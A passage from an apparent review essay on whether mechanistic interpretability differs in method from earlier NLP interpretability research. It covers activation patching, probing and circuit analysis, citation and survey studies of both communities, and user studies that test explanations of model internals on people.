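The scores are exact here because neither ReLU switches off. Suppose instead that *x* is (1, 3), so that *h*₂ falls to zero. The output rises by 7, from 1 to 8, but the gradient at the baseline predicts a rise of 3 × 3 = 9. Integrated gradients, a saliency method that averages the gradient along the path between the two inputs, gives the correct total of 7. In a deep network, gradient scores for inner layers can be wrong in the same way.

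Researchers therefore use the same formula to answer different questions. They score the input to learn which words influenced an answer, and they score the model's components to find a circuit. This difference is methodological, and a reader could recognise it without knowing who wrote the paper. Scoring components is not exclusive to MI, however. In 2020, three years before Nanda described attribution patching, Vig and colleagues noted that researchers could in principle calculate saliency for internal representations, and cited two earlier papers on the point.

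### Whether MI researchers reinvented these techniques

NLPI researchers complained that the MI community was reinventing their methods, but activation patching passed openly from one group to the next. Meng and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis suits this problem, and Belinkov is an author of both papers. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that their technique generalised the earlier one. The credit was lost later, when Nanda's popular guide traced the method only to ROME, so someone who learned the field from that guide could have thought patching was invented in 2022.

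It is harder to judge whether probing was reinvented, because Jacob Andreas's joke about this did not name a paper whose references could be checked. There is better evidence that researchers repeated an earlier debate. In 2018, at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to find information about a sentence's subject in a recurrent language model. They then adjusted the model's activations to preserve that information, and the model got better at choosing verbs that agreed with the subject. In 2024, researchers were urging similar causal tests for SAE features, which were new.

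Work on word embeddings and work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both drew on sparse coding, so similarities between them do not prove that one group overlooked the other. "Reinvented" is therefore mostly the wrong word for SAEs. It would still be fair to criticize particular papers for failing to cite close precedents, such as dictionary learning on BERT.

By 2025, some of these researchers were publishing under the mechanistic label, though their earlier techniques had not become any more mechanistic. Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop interchange interventions, and David Bau, who had helped develop ROME, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Nanda.

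### What was new in the later work

The strongest candidate for a real advance is the analysis of how components combine. In an induction circuit, one attention head adds to the activation at each token a record of the token before it. When the model reaches the last "A" in "ABABA", a head in a later layer attends to the earlier "B" tokens, because their records contain "A", and raises the probability that "B" comes next. Neither head could do this alone, so describing them separately would miss the mechanism.

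NLPI researchers had studied cooperation between heads, but not in this way. Vig and colleagues altered all the attention heads at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The largest difference was between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model, and they concluded that the heads acted mostly independently. In a two-head chain, altering either head could produce the full effect, so the separate effects would add up to about twice the joint one. Their measurement could therefore have provided some evidence of a chain, but not of what one head passed to the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the induction-head study moved beyond existing work, and they would have had good reason to name an earlier NLPI explanation of this kind if they knew of one.

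Claims about whole circuits have closer precedents. Vig and colleagues found that altering 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect on gender bias as altering all of them. They also examined the three most influential heads and described which words each attended to. Wang and colleagues went further in the same model by tracing the connections among 26 heads, testing the resulting circuit as a whole, and describing what some of the heads communicated. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises their finding that four heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal not to attend to the repeated name, which the signal identifies mostly by its position as the first or second name.

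Geiger and colleagues had come close to this by working in the opposite direction. They wrote down an algorithm, derived what each intervention should do, and searched BERT for a matching activation. Their test was more formal than many later ones, but they tested only one intermediate variable and did not map the components that computed it. Even earlier, in the 1990s, researchers extracted automata from recurrent networks. Researchers were therefore trying to recover networks' algorithms well before the first detailed circuit in a transformer language model appeared in 2022. This weakens the case for treating that aim as distinctive of MI. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats it that way, distinguishing MI mainly by its aim of comprehensive reverse engineering and its concern with safety.

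MI researchers also emphasise finding features that nobody specified in advance, which SAEs allow and probes do not. But NLP researchers had pursued the same aim by other means since at least 2015, when Karpathy and colleagues inspected neurons in a recurrent network and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Sparse word embeddings automated part of the search, and SAEs were a considerable practical advance because they made it possible on a far larger scale.

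Routine causal checks are the weakest candidate, although they matter most under the narrow technical definition. In 2020, Vig and colleagues wrote that NLP researchers had only "very recently" begun to explore causal approaches. They cited three examples: the 2018 study of verb agreement, Elazar and colleagues' removal of linguistic information from activations, and a study that trained language models to ignore a chosen concept. That list left out many single-neuron studies that had used interventions to confirm their findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that MI researchers who present attention patterns as explanations now validate them causally more often than their predecessors did, but they give no count. They also say that SAEs need resource-intensive causal validation, just as earlier neuron analyses did, and an SAE study without it is no more causal than a probe from 2016.

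## Citation data and surveys: who cites whom and how often people are tested

Saphra and Wiegreffe support most of their claims about the two communities with examples rather than counts. Other researchers have counted interpretability papers, citations and evaluations, though none set out to compare MI with NLPI. Their figures bear on whether the two communities read each other's work and whether MI researchers test explanations on people less often than others do.

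### Counting papers by keyword

Papers on mechanistic interpretability (MI) are hard to count because a keyword search misses relevant papers and returns irrelevant ones. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Bianka Kowalska and Halina Kwaśnicka searched three databases in the spring of 2025 and ran into both problems. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" misses some relevant work because some researchers don't know the term, some use techniques like probing that came under the label only later, and some publish on blogs that the databases don't cover. It also returns papers that have nothing to do with interpreting neural networks, because scientists in many fields look for mechanisms. Most of the results from PubMed, a medical database, were of this kind, including a study of brain tumours.

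Adding a second search term filters out some irrelevant papers but also excludes more relevant ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried adding "neural networks", which excluded too much, and settled on "machine learning". In the Web of Science database, "mechanistic interpretability" alone found 23 papers from 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence" found 1,963. Even the small counts are unreliable, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a total of 24 for the mechanistic interpretability search in April 2025, but elsewhere their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35.

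They conclude that interest in MI is still limited compared with other areas of XAI. *Mechanist* (2026) gives a very different impression. It describes a database of about 13,000 studies, supplemented with research blogs. The database's developers selected studies by their relevance to MI rather than by label, because researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms.

A keyword search measures how many researchers use the label "mechanistic interpretability", while selecting papers by relevance measures how much work fits the selector's idea of the field. The keyword count can rise because researchers do new work or because they rename work they would have done anyway. Many NLP interpretability researchers adopted the label once it was popular, so some of the field's recorded growth probably comes from renaming.

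### The reach of interpretability research within NLP

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked whether interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of NLP. They started with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. Of these, 477 were interpretability and analysis papers. They then added every paper that these conference papers cite or that cites them, for a total of 185,384 papers in the citation graph. A classifier predicted the research area of the added papers from their titles and abstracts. It distinguished interpretability papers from others with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

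In 2023, a randomly chosen interpretability paper had a 57% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas of NLP, but those areas also drew many of their citations from outside. Interpretability papers ranked second, after those on large language models, in how often they lay on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers.

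Researchers may cite a paper only out of politeness, so Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability. They found that 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

They also surveyed 138 members of the NLP community, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the respondents, 133 considered the research important and only nine said it did not affect their work. Among those who worked on other topics, 60% said it had given them research ideas. The respondents most involved in interpretability rated its contribution to progress in NLP lower than the others did. The sample was not representative, since 41% were PhD students and only five were full professors. People who dislike interpretability may also have ignored the survey.

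These results are good evidence that NLPI was not an isolated specialty within NLP, but they can't show how isolated it was from MI. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their starting set left out BlackboxNLP, the main machine-learning conferences, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's posts, so it missed most of the places where MI researchers published. They also put all interpretability work in one category, so their method would count an MI paper citing an older study of probes as interpretability research citing itself. The survey does show some contact, because respondents named forum and blog posts among the work that had influenced them.

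### Measuring a gap between MI and NLPI

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often MI and NLPI papers cite each other. A suitable method exists, however. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, measured the flow of citations between areas of XAI. For two groups of papers, A and B, they calculated

citation rate = citations between A and B / (papers in A × papers in B)

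Two groups of 50 papers could have up to 2,500 such links, so 25 citations would be a rate of 1%. Whether that is low or high depends on how much the groups have in common. Cunningham and Greene therefore used a statistical model to predict the rate from how similar the groups were in their titles, abstracts and citations to the rest of the literature. If the model predicted 3% and the actual rate was 1%, they would call the difference a knowledge gap.

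They applied this to 20,604 papers on or related to XAI, with 306,668 citations. Some of the gaps they found were between groups working on the same topic, such as computer vision for medical images. NLPI researchers describe a gap of this kind when they complain that the MI community overlooks their work. But MI was not one of the groups in the study, and the core collection of XAI papers dates from the end of 2022, before most of the disputed MI papers appeared.

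The same calculation could help to show whether the distinction between MI and NLPI is social. If the two groups wrote about similar things but rarely cited each other, their methods would not explain the gap. A study like this would have to avoid two mistakes:

- **Sorting papers by their citations.** Cunningham and Greene identified their groups by looking for papers with dense citations among them. Groups found in this way will nearly always cite each other less than they cite themselves, so a study of MI and NLPI should assign papers by some other means.
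- **Sorting papers by label.** Many recent NLPI papers carry the MI label too, so they would end up in the wrong group.

Sorting papers by the lead author's background, as Saphra and Wiegreffe did, avoids both mistakes. It would also be sensible to predict the citation rate from content alone. Two communities may cite different literature because they don't talk to each other, and a model that uses this difference would predict few citations between them and so underestimate the gap.

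### Methods inside and outside NLP

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, compared the interpretability methods that researchers apply to text models in NLP and in other fields. They retrieved 14,676 papers from the previous decade and used a language model to select 2,009 as relevant from their titles and abstracts, then to label each paper's field and method. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers and agreed with over 90% of the labels for both field and method.

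They defined mechanistic interpretability by technique, as a category that includes activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens but not probing. The table shows some of their results for papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models:

| Method | Share of NLP papers | Share of papers in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations in plain language | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Feature attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 19.4% | 24.3% |
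| Mechanistic interpretability | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Probing | 10.6% | 3.5% |

SHAP, like LIME, scores the input features behind a prediction. Calderon and Reichart treat researchers in NLP as developers and those in other fields mostly as non-developers, and conclude that non-developers care less about a model's internals. The figures fit this conclusion, but they also fit their other explanation, that people choose methods with convenient software. A doctor who would value an account of a model's internals might still use SHAP because it is quick to install. Neuroscience is an exception. Probing accounts for 64% of the papers there because neuroscientists use it to compare a model's representations with brain activity.

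In this table, probing and MI are both much more common in NLP than elsewhere. The large difference is between methods that study internals and methods that explain outputs to a user. A rule about methods also works best for separating these two groups.

The data also count against the narrow technical definition. Over the decade, MI made up about 12% of the NLP papers, but the model classed only 5.2% of NLP papers as using causal methods. Even if all the causal papers were MI papers, more than half of the MI papers would not have used causal methods. The model worked from abstracts, though, and may have missed interventions that researchers did not describe in causal terms.

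### User studies at machine-learning conferences

The best data on evaluation come from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that explainability research needs firmer foundations. They analysed 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. To find them, they searched abstracts for words like "interpretability" and "explainable", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the papers mainly about explaining models. The same model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, so a "yes" for faithfulness means that the paper reported testing it, not that the test was good.

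Moshkovitz and colleagues give the period as 2023–2024, although their detailed results also cover ICLR 2025. As a check, they repeated the analysis on papers from CVPR and ACL in 2025:

| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Mainly about concept-based explanations, including SAEs | 31% | 42% | 25% |
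| Mainly about feature attribution | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Includes a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

The topics can overlap, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many SAE papers also present themselves as MI. In the main sample, 77% of papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 4% simulated a user study without human participants. The 19% for MI corresponds to about 117 papers at three conferences, which confirms that the keyword search in Web of Science missed many papers.

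To check the model's accuracy, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). Because they checked so few of its more than 12,000 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, those mistakes alone would nearly account for the 11% it reported. It probably did better on this question, since a user study is easier to recognise than something like a formal definition of interpretability, but the 11% is still a rough estimate.

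Moshkovitz and colleagues do not report how common user studies were within each topic, even in their appendices, so the rate for MI is unknown. About 68 of the 617 papers included a user study. The rate would be 0% for MI and about 14% for everything else if none of those 68 was an MI paper, and 58% for MI and 0% for everything else if all of them were. The published totals allow both extremes, though neither is likely.

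Comparing conferences gives only weak evidence about whether MI researchers run fewer user studies. MI's share of the papers ranged from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025. If MI researchers never ran user studies and everyone else ran them at a constant rate, the overall rate should have been about a quarter lower at ICLR 2025 than at ICML 2023. The rates were almost the same, 11.0% at ICLR 2025 and 10.5% at ICML 2023. However, the ICML 2023 fractions fit a sample of only 38 papers, in which one more user study would raise the rate by almost three points. ACL and CVPR also had nearly equal rates of user studies, although MI was more than three times as common at ACL. Those rates fit totals of 11 user studies in 56 papers and 5 in 26, which are also too small to be conclusive.

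### A survey of people who use explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners and based their main results on the 34 who had used methods that explain a model after it has been trained. The other nine had used only models simple enough to understand directly. Each respondent described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions.

Feature attribution was by far the most common kind of method, used by 24 of the 34. Only four had used MI. In the conference papers, by contrast, the two topics were about equally common, though the comparison is loose because the survey recorded which methods people used and the literature review recorded each paper's main topic. The gap is what one would expect if much MI research is still done by researchers for other researchers.

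To check whether their explanations were correct, 44% of respondents compared them with expert knowledge, 38% did sanity checks and 35% used a quantitative measure. Only 12% (four people) ran a user study, while 24% did not check or assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. The two most common difficulties were not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation, which 44% reported, and explaining the results to end users.

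Half of the respondents intended their explanations for experts outside machine learning, and 29% for non-experts. So even among people who mostly used feature attribution, user studies were much rarer than projects meant for users. The survey had 34 respondents, 71% of them from universities, so these figures may not hold for practitioners in general.

### The claim that fewer than 1% of papers test with humans

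Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database, including preprints. They then searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human testing, which left 253 papers. After removing 16 that were off topic, they read the remaining 237 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had evaluated an explanation method with people.

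The weakness is that Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that passed the second search and counted the other 18,001 as having no human evaluation because their titles and abstracts lacked certain phrases. The search required a word like "human" or "user" followed closely by a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 60 participants" would have counted as untested unless its title or abstract also contained one of the chosen phrases. The search would also have missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text.

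The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. If 5% of the unread papers had tested explanations on people, there would be about 900 more such papers, and the overall rate would be 5.6%. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the rate only to 7%. That supports their view that human testing is uncommon, but they did not read a sample of the excluded papers to estimate the error.

They cite earlier reviews with higher rates. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. Wells and Bednarz found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. Tim Miller and colleagues, however, found none in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop.

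| Papers counted | How the reviewers identified human evaluation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus (Suh and colleagues) | Phrases in the title or abstract, then reading | 0.7% |
| The 237 of these that they read and found on topic | Reading | 54% |
| 617 papers at three machine-learning conferences (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | A language model's answer about what the paper claims | 11% |
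| 300 papers at leading AI conferences (Nauta and colleagues) | A systematic review | About 20% |

Most of the variation comes from how the reviewers counted. The first two rows divide the same 128 papers by different totals. Neither total is good for estimating how often researchers test explanations, because the larger includes thousands of papers that nobody checked and the smaller includes only papers chosen because they mentioned testing.

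The rates also depend on the type of venue surveyed. Suh and colleagues left out workshop papers, while Moshkovitz and colleagues left out human-computer interaction conferences, where they note user studies are more common. Definitions also differ. Suh and colleagues accepted any evaluation of the method with people, however weak. Some papers only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, and 13 of the 128 did not say how many people took part. All these rates would fall if the surveys counted only evaluations in which intended users did a realistic task.

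### Whether MI researchers test less than others

None of these studies shows that MI researchers avoid human participants more than other interpretability researchers do. Showing this would require separate rates for MI and for comparable work outside it, but the published figures give only overall rates. A low overall rate makes the claim harder to establish, because a lack of user studies in MI would then be normal for the field. At the three machine-learning conferences, about five times as many papers claimed to test faithfulness as included a user study, and only about a fifth of those papers were about MI.

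For the same reason, a reader's impression of the MI literature is weak evidence. If MI papers include user studies at the overall rate of 11%, someone who read 20 of them at random would still have about a 10% chance of finding none (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). She would have to read 26 for that chance to fall below 5%, and she would have to pick them at random rather than read only the best-known ones.

NLPI faces the same complaint. When Mosbach and colleagues asked NLP researchers what was missing from interpretability work, some said user studies and more human-centred approaches. Mosbach and colleagues recommended both to the whole field.

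A fair comparison must also match papers by purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and largely exempt research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding. Suh and colleagues likewise accept that some work on how a system functions may not need broad human testing. If MI researchers do run fewer user studies, it could be because more of them write for other researchers. Testing this would require comparing MI papers with NLPI papers that also study internals for a research audience, and reading the papers in full rather than searching their abstracts.

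## Experiments that test explanations of model internals on human participants

The claim that mechanistic interpretability (MI) avoids human participants could mean that its researchers never test explanations on people, that they rarely do, or that they don't need to. If any of these were true of MI and false of neighbouring fields, MI would differ from them in how it evaluates explanations, and a reader could spot this methodological difference in a paper without knowing who wrote it.

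It is hard to find a published claim that MI researchers never run user studies. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to claiming that they seldom do, stating that "almost all evidence about how users read interpretability output comes from elsewhere", mainly from research on feature attribution. But attribution methods are older and more widely used, so most of the evidence could concern them even if MI researchers ran user studies just as often. Published rates of user studies can't settle the question either, because none of them separates MI from other work. The claim that MI researchers need not run user studies has the clearest defence, which dates from the first essay in the Circuits thread.

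### Whether explanations have to work for people

At the end of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described two common proposals for evaluating interpretability research, benchmarks from people trained in deep learning and user studies from people in human-computer interaction. They suggested a third standard, taken from natural science, in which researchers treat a network as biologists treat an organism and make claims about it that an experiment could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when she edits its weights. The result doesn't depend on who reads the explanation. They also complained that researchers tended to evaluate whether a method was useful rather than whether it led to true statements about the network.

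Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "ontic" condition supports this argument. It requires an explanation to refer to real entities inside the model, and whether a curve detector exists doesn't depend on what a survey participant thinks of it. User studies may even lead researchers to prefer the wrong explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate XAI, reports the objection that such studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect over ones that better reflect the network.

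A related argument is that MI explanations are for experts. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes interpretability as laborious work that requires careful analysis by a human specialist. If so, a crowd worker's failure to follow a circuit doesn't count against the explanation, just as a lay reader's failure to follow a proof doesn't count against the theorem. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend the specialist's own inspection as rigorous evidence. Early microscopists didn't need statistics to know that cells were real, because what they saw was too structured to be noise or a flaw in the lens. Olah and Jermyn think the same is true of the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. In their own work, summary statistics once made a new way of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look promising, until they inspected the features and found that the statistics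 were misleading.

The reply to both arguments starts from MI's own definitions, two of which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop wanted to turn a network's algorithms into "human-understandable mechanisms", and Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to recovering "human-readable source code". Whether people can understand something depends partly on the people, so editing weights can't establish it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. An experimenter can test whether someone has that ability. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and on what she wants to do with the explanation.

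Explanations meant for experts should still be tested in a study, with experts as the participants. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. A researcher who judges her own explanation already knows what it is supposed to mean, so colleagues who have not seen her hypothesis would be better judges.

Whether MI research needs human participants depends on what it claims. Suppose a researcher has labelled an SAE feature "tree branches". She can find out whether the model uses the feature by switching it off and measuring the output, without any participants. But if she claims that people can tell from the label when the feature will be active, she needs to test that claim on people, or on a substitute that has been checked against people. Any paper that calls its features interpretable needs the same kind of test.

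### Guessing what a unit responds to

Explanations of model internals have been tested on human participants since at least 2021. Olah and colleagues had relied on feature visualisations, which are images generated to activate a unit (a neuron or similar small component) as strongly as possible. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether these images help people predict what a unit responds to. The images helped, but no more than ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same unit.

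Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended this experiment to nine image classifiers. Their task works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a layer of the model at random, then a unit in that layer.
2. They collect 18 reference images, nine that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These are either photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, or feature visualisations.
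3. A participant sees the reference images together with two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly.
4. She picks the photograph that she thinks activates the unit more strongly, and rates her confidence.

The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5. Crowd workers had to pass practice trials and then answer 40 real questions mixed with five easy ones that caught inattentive participants.

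Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units, but only about 76,000 responses passed every quality check. Some of the rejected responses may have been good, since the researchers excluded over 10,000 of them only because the worker had already taken part.

None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had found their curve circuit. It was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, while the largest of the nine had 89 million. Some of the others had also been trained on 400 million images rather than one million. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Photographs helped participants more than feature visualisations did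 for every model tested with both.

Researchers had developed feature visualisation mostly on GoogLeNet, so the technique may suit that network best and bias the comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a procedure to adjust the most important settings for each model, but they could not revisit every design choice. The results with photographs avoid this problem, and they show no benefit from scale either.

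The score of 80% also makes the units look easier to understand than they are. In the main experiment, the two new photographs were among the images that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, which is only a small part of what the unit does.

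Someone who holds that mechanistic interpretability never tests explanations on human participants could reply that these researchers were vision scientists who had borrowed the label. They worked in Tübingen and used methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, and they presented a version of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* at a workshop on XAI. But anyone who replies this way is using "mechanistic" as the name of a community, and so gives up the claim that avoiding participants is part of the method. It's also unclear whether these researchers were outside that community, since Brendel had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism.

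### Rating and using sparse features

Zimmermann and colleagues state that their task assumes each unit represents one feature. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because that assumption often fails. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) both had people rate SAE features from language models.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar study on image models. To reduce their own bias, the researchers recruited 16 students with no specialised knowledge of MI. Each student spent about two hours looking at visualisations of SAE features and neurons, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each one was interpretable. This method can compare many features quickly, but it only records the students' impressions. Two students could both answer "yes" while having different concepts in mind,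 and both could be wrong about when the feature is active.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well participants understood two hand-picked features of an SAE, one that responds to leafless branches and one that responds to water. The study began with 21 participants, who looked at five images that strongly activate a feature and tried to name the concept. They then predicted the feature's activation in ten images, marking each of 16 regions as low, medium or high. This is a much better test than a rating, but two hand-picked features can't represent thousands. It is also slow, taking 25 minutes on average for the two features. At that pace, one person would need about 1,280 hours for the 6,144 features of a modest SAE on GPT-2 small.

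Other studies from 2026 examine what people do with MI tools. For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers met each participant on a two-hour video call, taught them to use a tool called SAEfarer, and let them explore a text classifier through its SAE features. The researchers suggested questions, such as which features accompany the model's mistakes. Open-ended sessions like these can show how people use features, but not whether people would have done worse without the features.

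Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens, a tool that lets people without machine-learning training run activation patching and the logit lens in a web browser. For example, a user can type one unfinished sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another about the Colosseum, drag one activation from the first to the second, and see the prediction change from "Rome" to "Paris". The researchers randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or a comparison tool, Transformer Explainer, which is an interactive guide to how language models are built. They then tested the participants' knowledge of how such models generate text.

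The comparison was inconclusive, and Lincroft and colleagues claim neither that PatchLens was better nor that the two tools were equally good. The groups differed more clearly in behaviour, as 21 of the 32 PatchLens participants wrote their own prompts, but only one of the 29 in the other group did. PatchLens participants also reported less mental effort. Since both groups used a teaching tool, the study could not show how much anyone learned compared with using no tool.

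In a smaller workshop that came before the tool, thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on prompts of their own. One typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that several intermediate layers predicted "steward" before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student had made an interesting observation about gender stereotypes but didn't know how to draw firm conclusions from it. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that non-experts could run the technique but struggled to design an experiment around it. This gives some support to the view that MI explanations need expert readers, at least when readers have to produce the explanations themselves.

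### Replacing people with automated scores

Human testing doesn't scale to whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is very small by current standards.

For language models, researchers turned to other language models as substitutes for people. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of SAE features, quotes a description of the procedure. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

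score = correlation(predicted activations, actual activations)

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of passages. Suppose a feature responds to coffee but also to coffins, and the language model describes it as "coffee":

| Passage | Actual activation | Activation predicted from "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| A café menu | 8 | 9 |
| A guide to espresso | 10 | 9 |
| A funeral | 6 | 0 |
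| A weather report | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over all four passages is 0.80. Without the funeral passage it rises to 0.98, so the description would look nearly perfect in a test that had no passage about coffins.

This score compares a description with the feature's activations, which is a reasonable check of the description's accuracy, but it doesn't involve people. Using it to measure human understanding assumes that a description that helps a language model make predictions would help a person equally, and that assumption needs a separate test. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* provides a small one, because its participants did the same two tasks as the researchers' automated system, though only for two features.

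In vision, human answers were the standard from the start. Zimmermann and colleagues published participants' responses as a dataset so that others could develop automated measures and check them against people. They tested whether units are easier to interpret if they respond to one small area of an image or are rarely active, but neither property predicted the human scores. In 2024 they published an automated measure that correlated well with the human data, and confirmed it in a new experiment with participants. The measure is therefore a better-supported substitute for human judgements than a language model's score alone, but only for the original task of recognising the images that activate a unit most.

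The distinction becomes more important if developers train models to score well on automated measures of interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that such measures will make it possible to optimise models for interpretability directly. The resulting units could score well without being any clearer to people, so developers would need to run new human tests after training.

### Experiments on feature attribution

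Researchers who test attribution methods on people often set a different task, in which participants have to predict the model's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such experiments with 1,150 crowd workers. Participants first studied images with the model's answers and heatmaps showing which parts of each image had mattered. They then saw new images without heatmaps and predicted what the model would answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps at this stage because an explanation can give away the answer. They compared accuracy with that of people who had never seen heatmaps:

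utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. The researchers tested six attribution methods on three problems:

| Problem | Lowest utility | Highest utility | Uninformative heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling huskies from wolves, where the model relied on the background | 1.06 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Classifying leaves, which is hard for non-experts | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
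| A set of ImageNet images, half of which the model got wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last column is for a control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the model. On the husky problem, participants predicted the model's output correctly 82% of the time on average with Grad-CAM, the best method, and 62% without explanations. On the ImageNet problem, no method helped. The results show that a method that works on one problem may be useless on another, but they don't support a general claim that explanations fail to improve people's predictions.

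Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. This is the strongest experimental evidence against the "need not" claim, because it shows that researchers can't assume a faithful explanation will be useful. However, the finding covers only attribution methods, and researchers would need to test circuits before extending it to them.

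Other experiments have been more discouraging. Arora and colleagues found that popular explanations of individual predictions did not help people edit a text to lower a BERT classifier's confidence. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), lay participants had to discover a model's biases. The researchers took unusual care, with more than ten pilot studies and three tutorial videos, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice. According to Colin and colleagues, the study found neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations useful.

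It would be a mistake to compare these results directly with those for MI, because the participants were doing different things:

| Study | What participants saw | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Images that activate one unit strongly or weakly | Choose which of two new images activates it more |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Visualisations of one feature | Judge whether it is interpretable |
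| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | Images that activate one feature | Name the concept and predict activations |
| Lincroft and colleagues | A tool for the logit lens and patching | Answer questions about how models generate text |
| Colin and colleagues | Heatmaps with the model's answers | Predict the model's answers to new images |

A participant could score 100% on the two-choice task for a unit and still be unable to predict the model's answer, which depends on how thousands of units work together. Someone who learned that a model classifies any animal on snow as a husky could predict its answers well without knowing about any of its units. Comparing an average of 80% on one task with 82% on the other therefore doesn't show which kind of explanation is better.

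Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task would allow a fairer comparison, as would their counterfactual simulation task, in which participants say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. An experimenter could run each task once with a circuit and once with a heatmap of the same model, but none of the five studies in the table does this.

### The protocol in *Understanding AI from the Inside*

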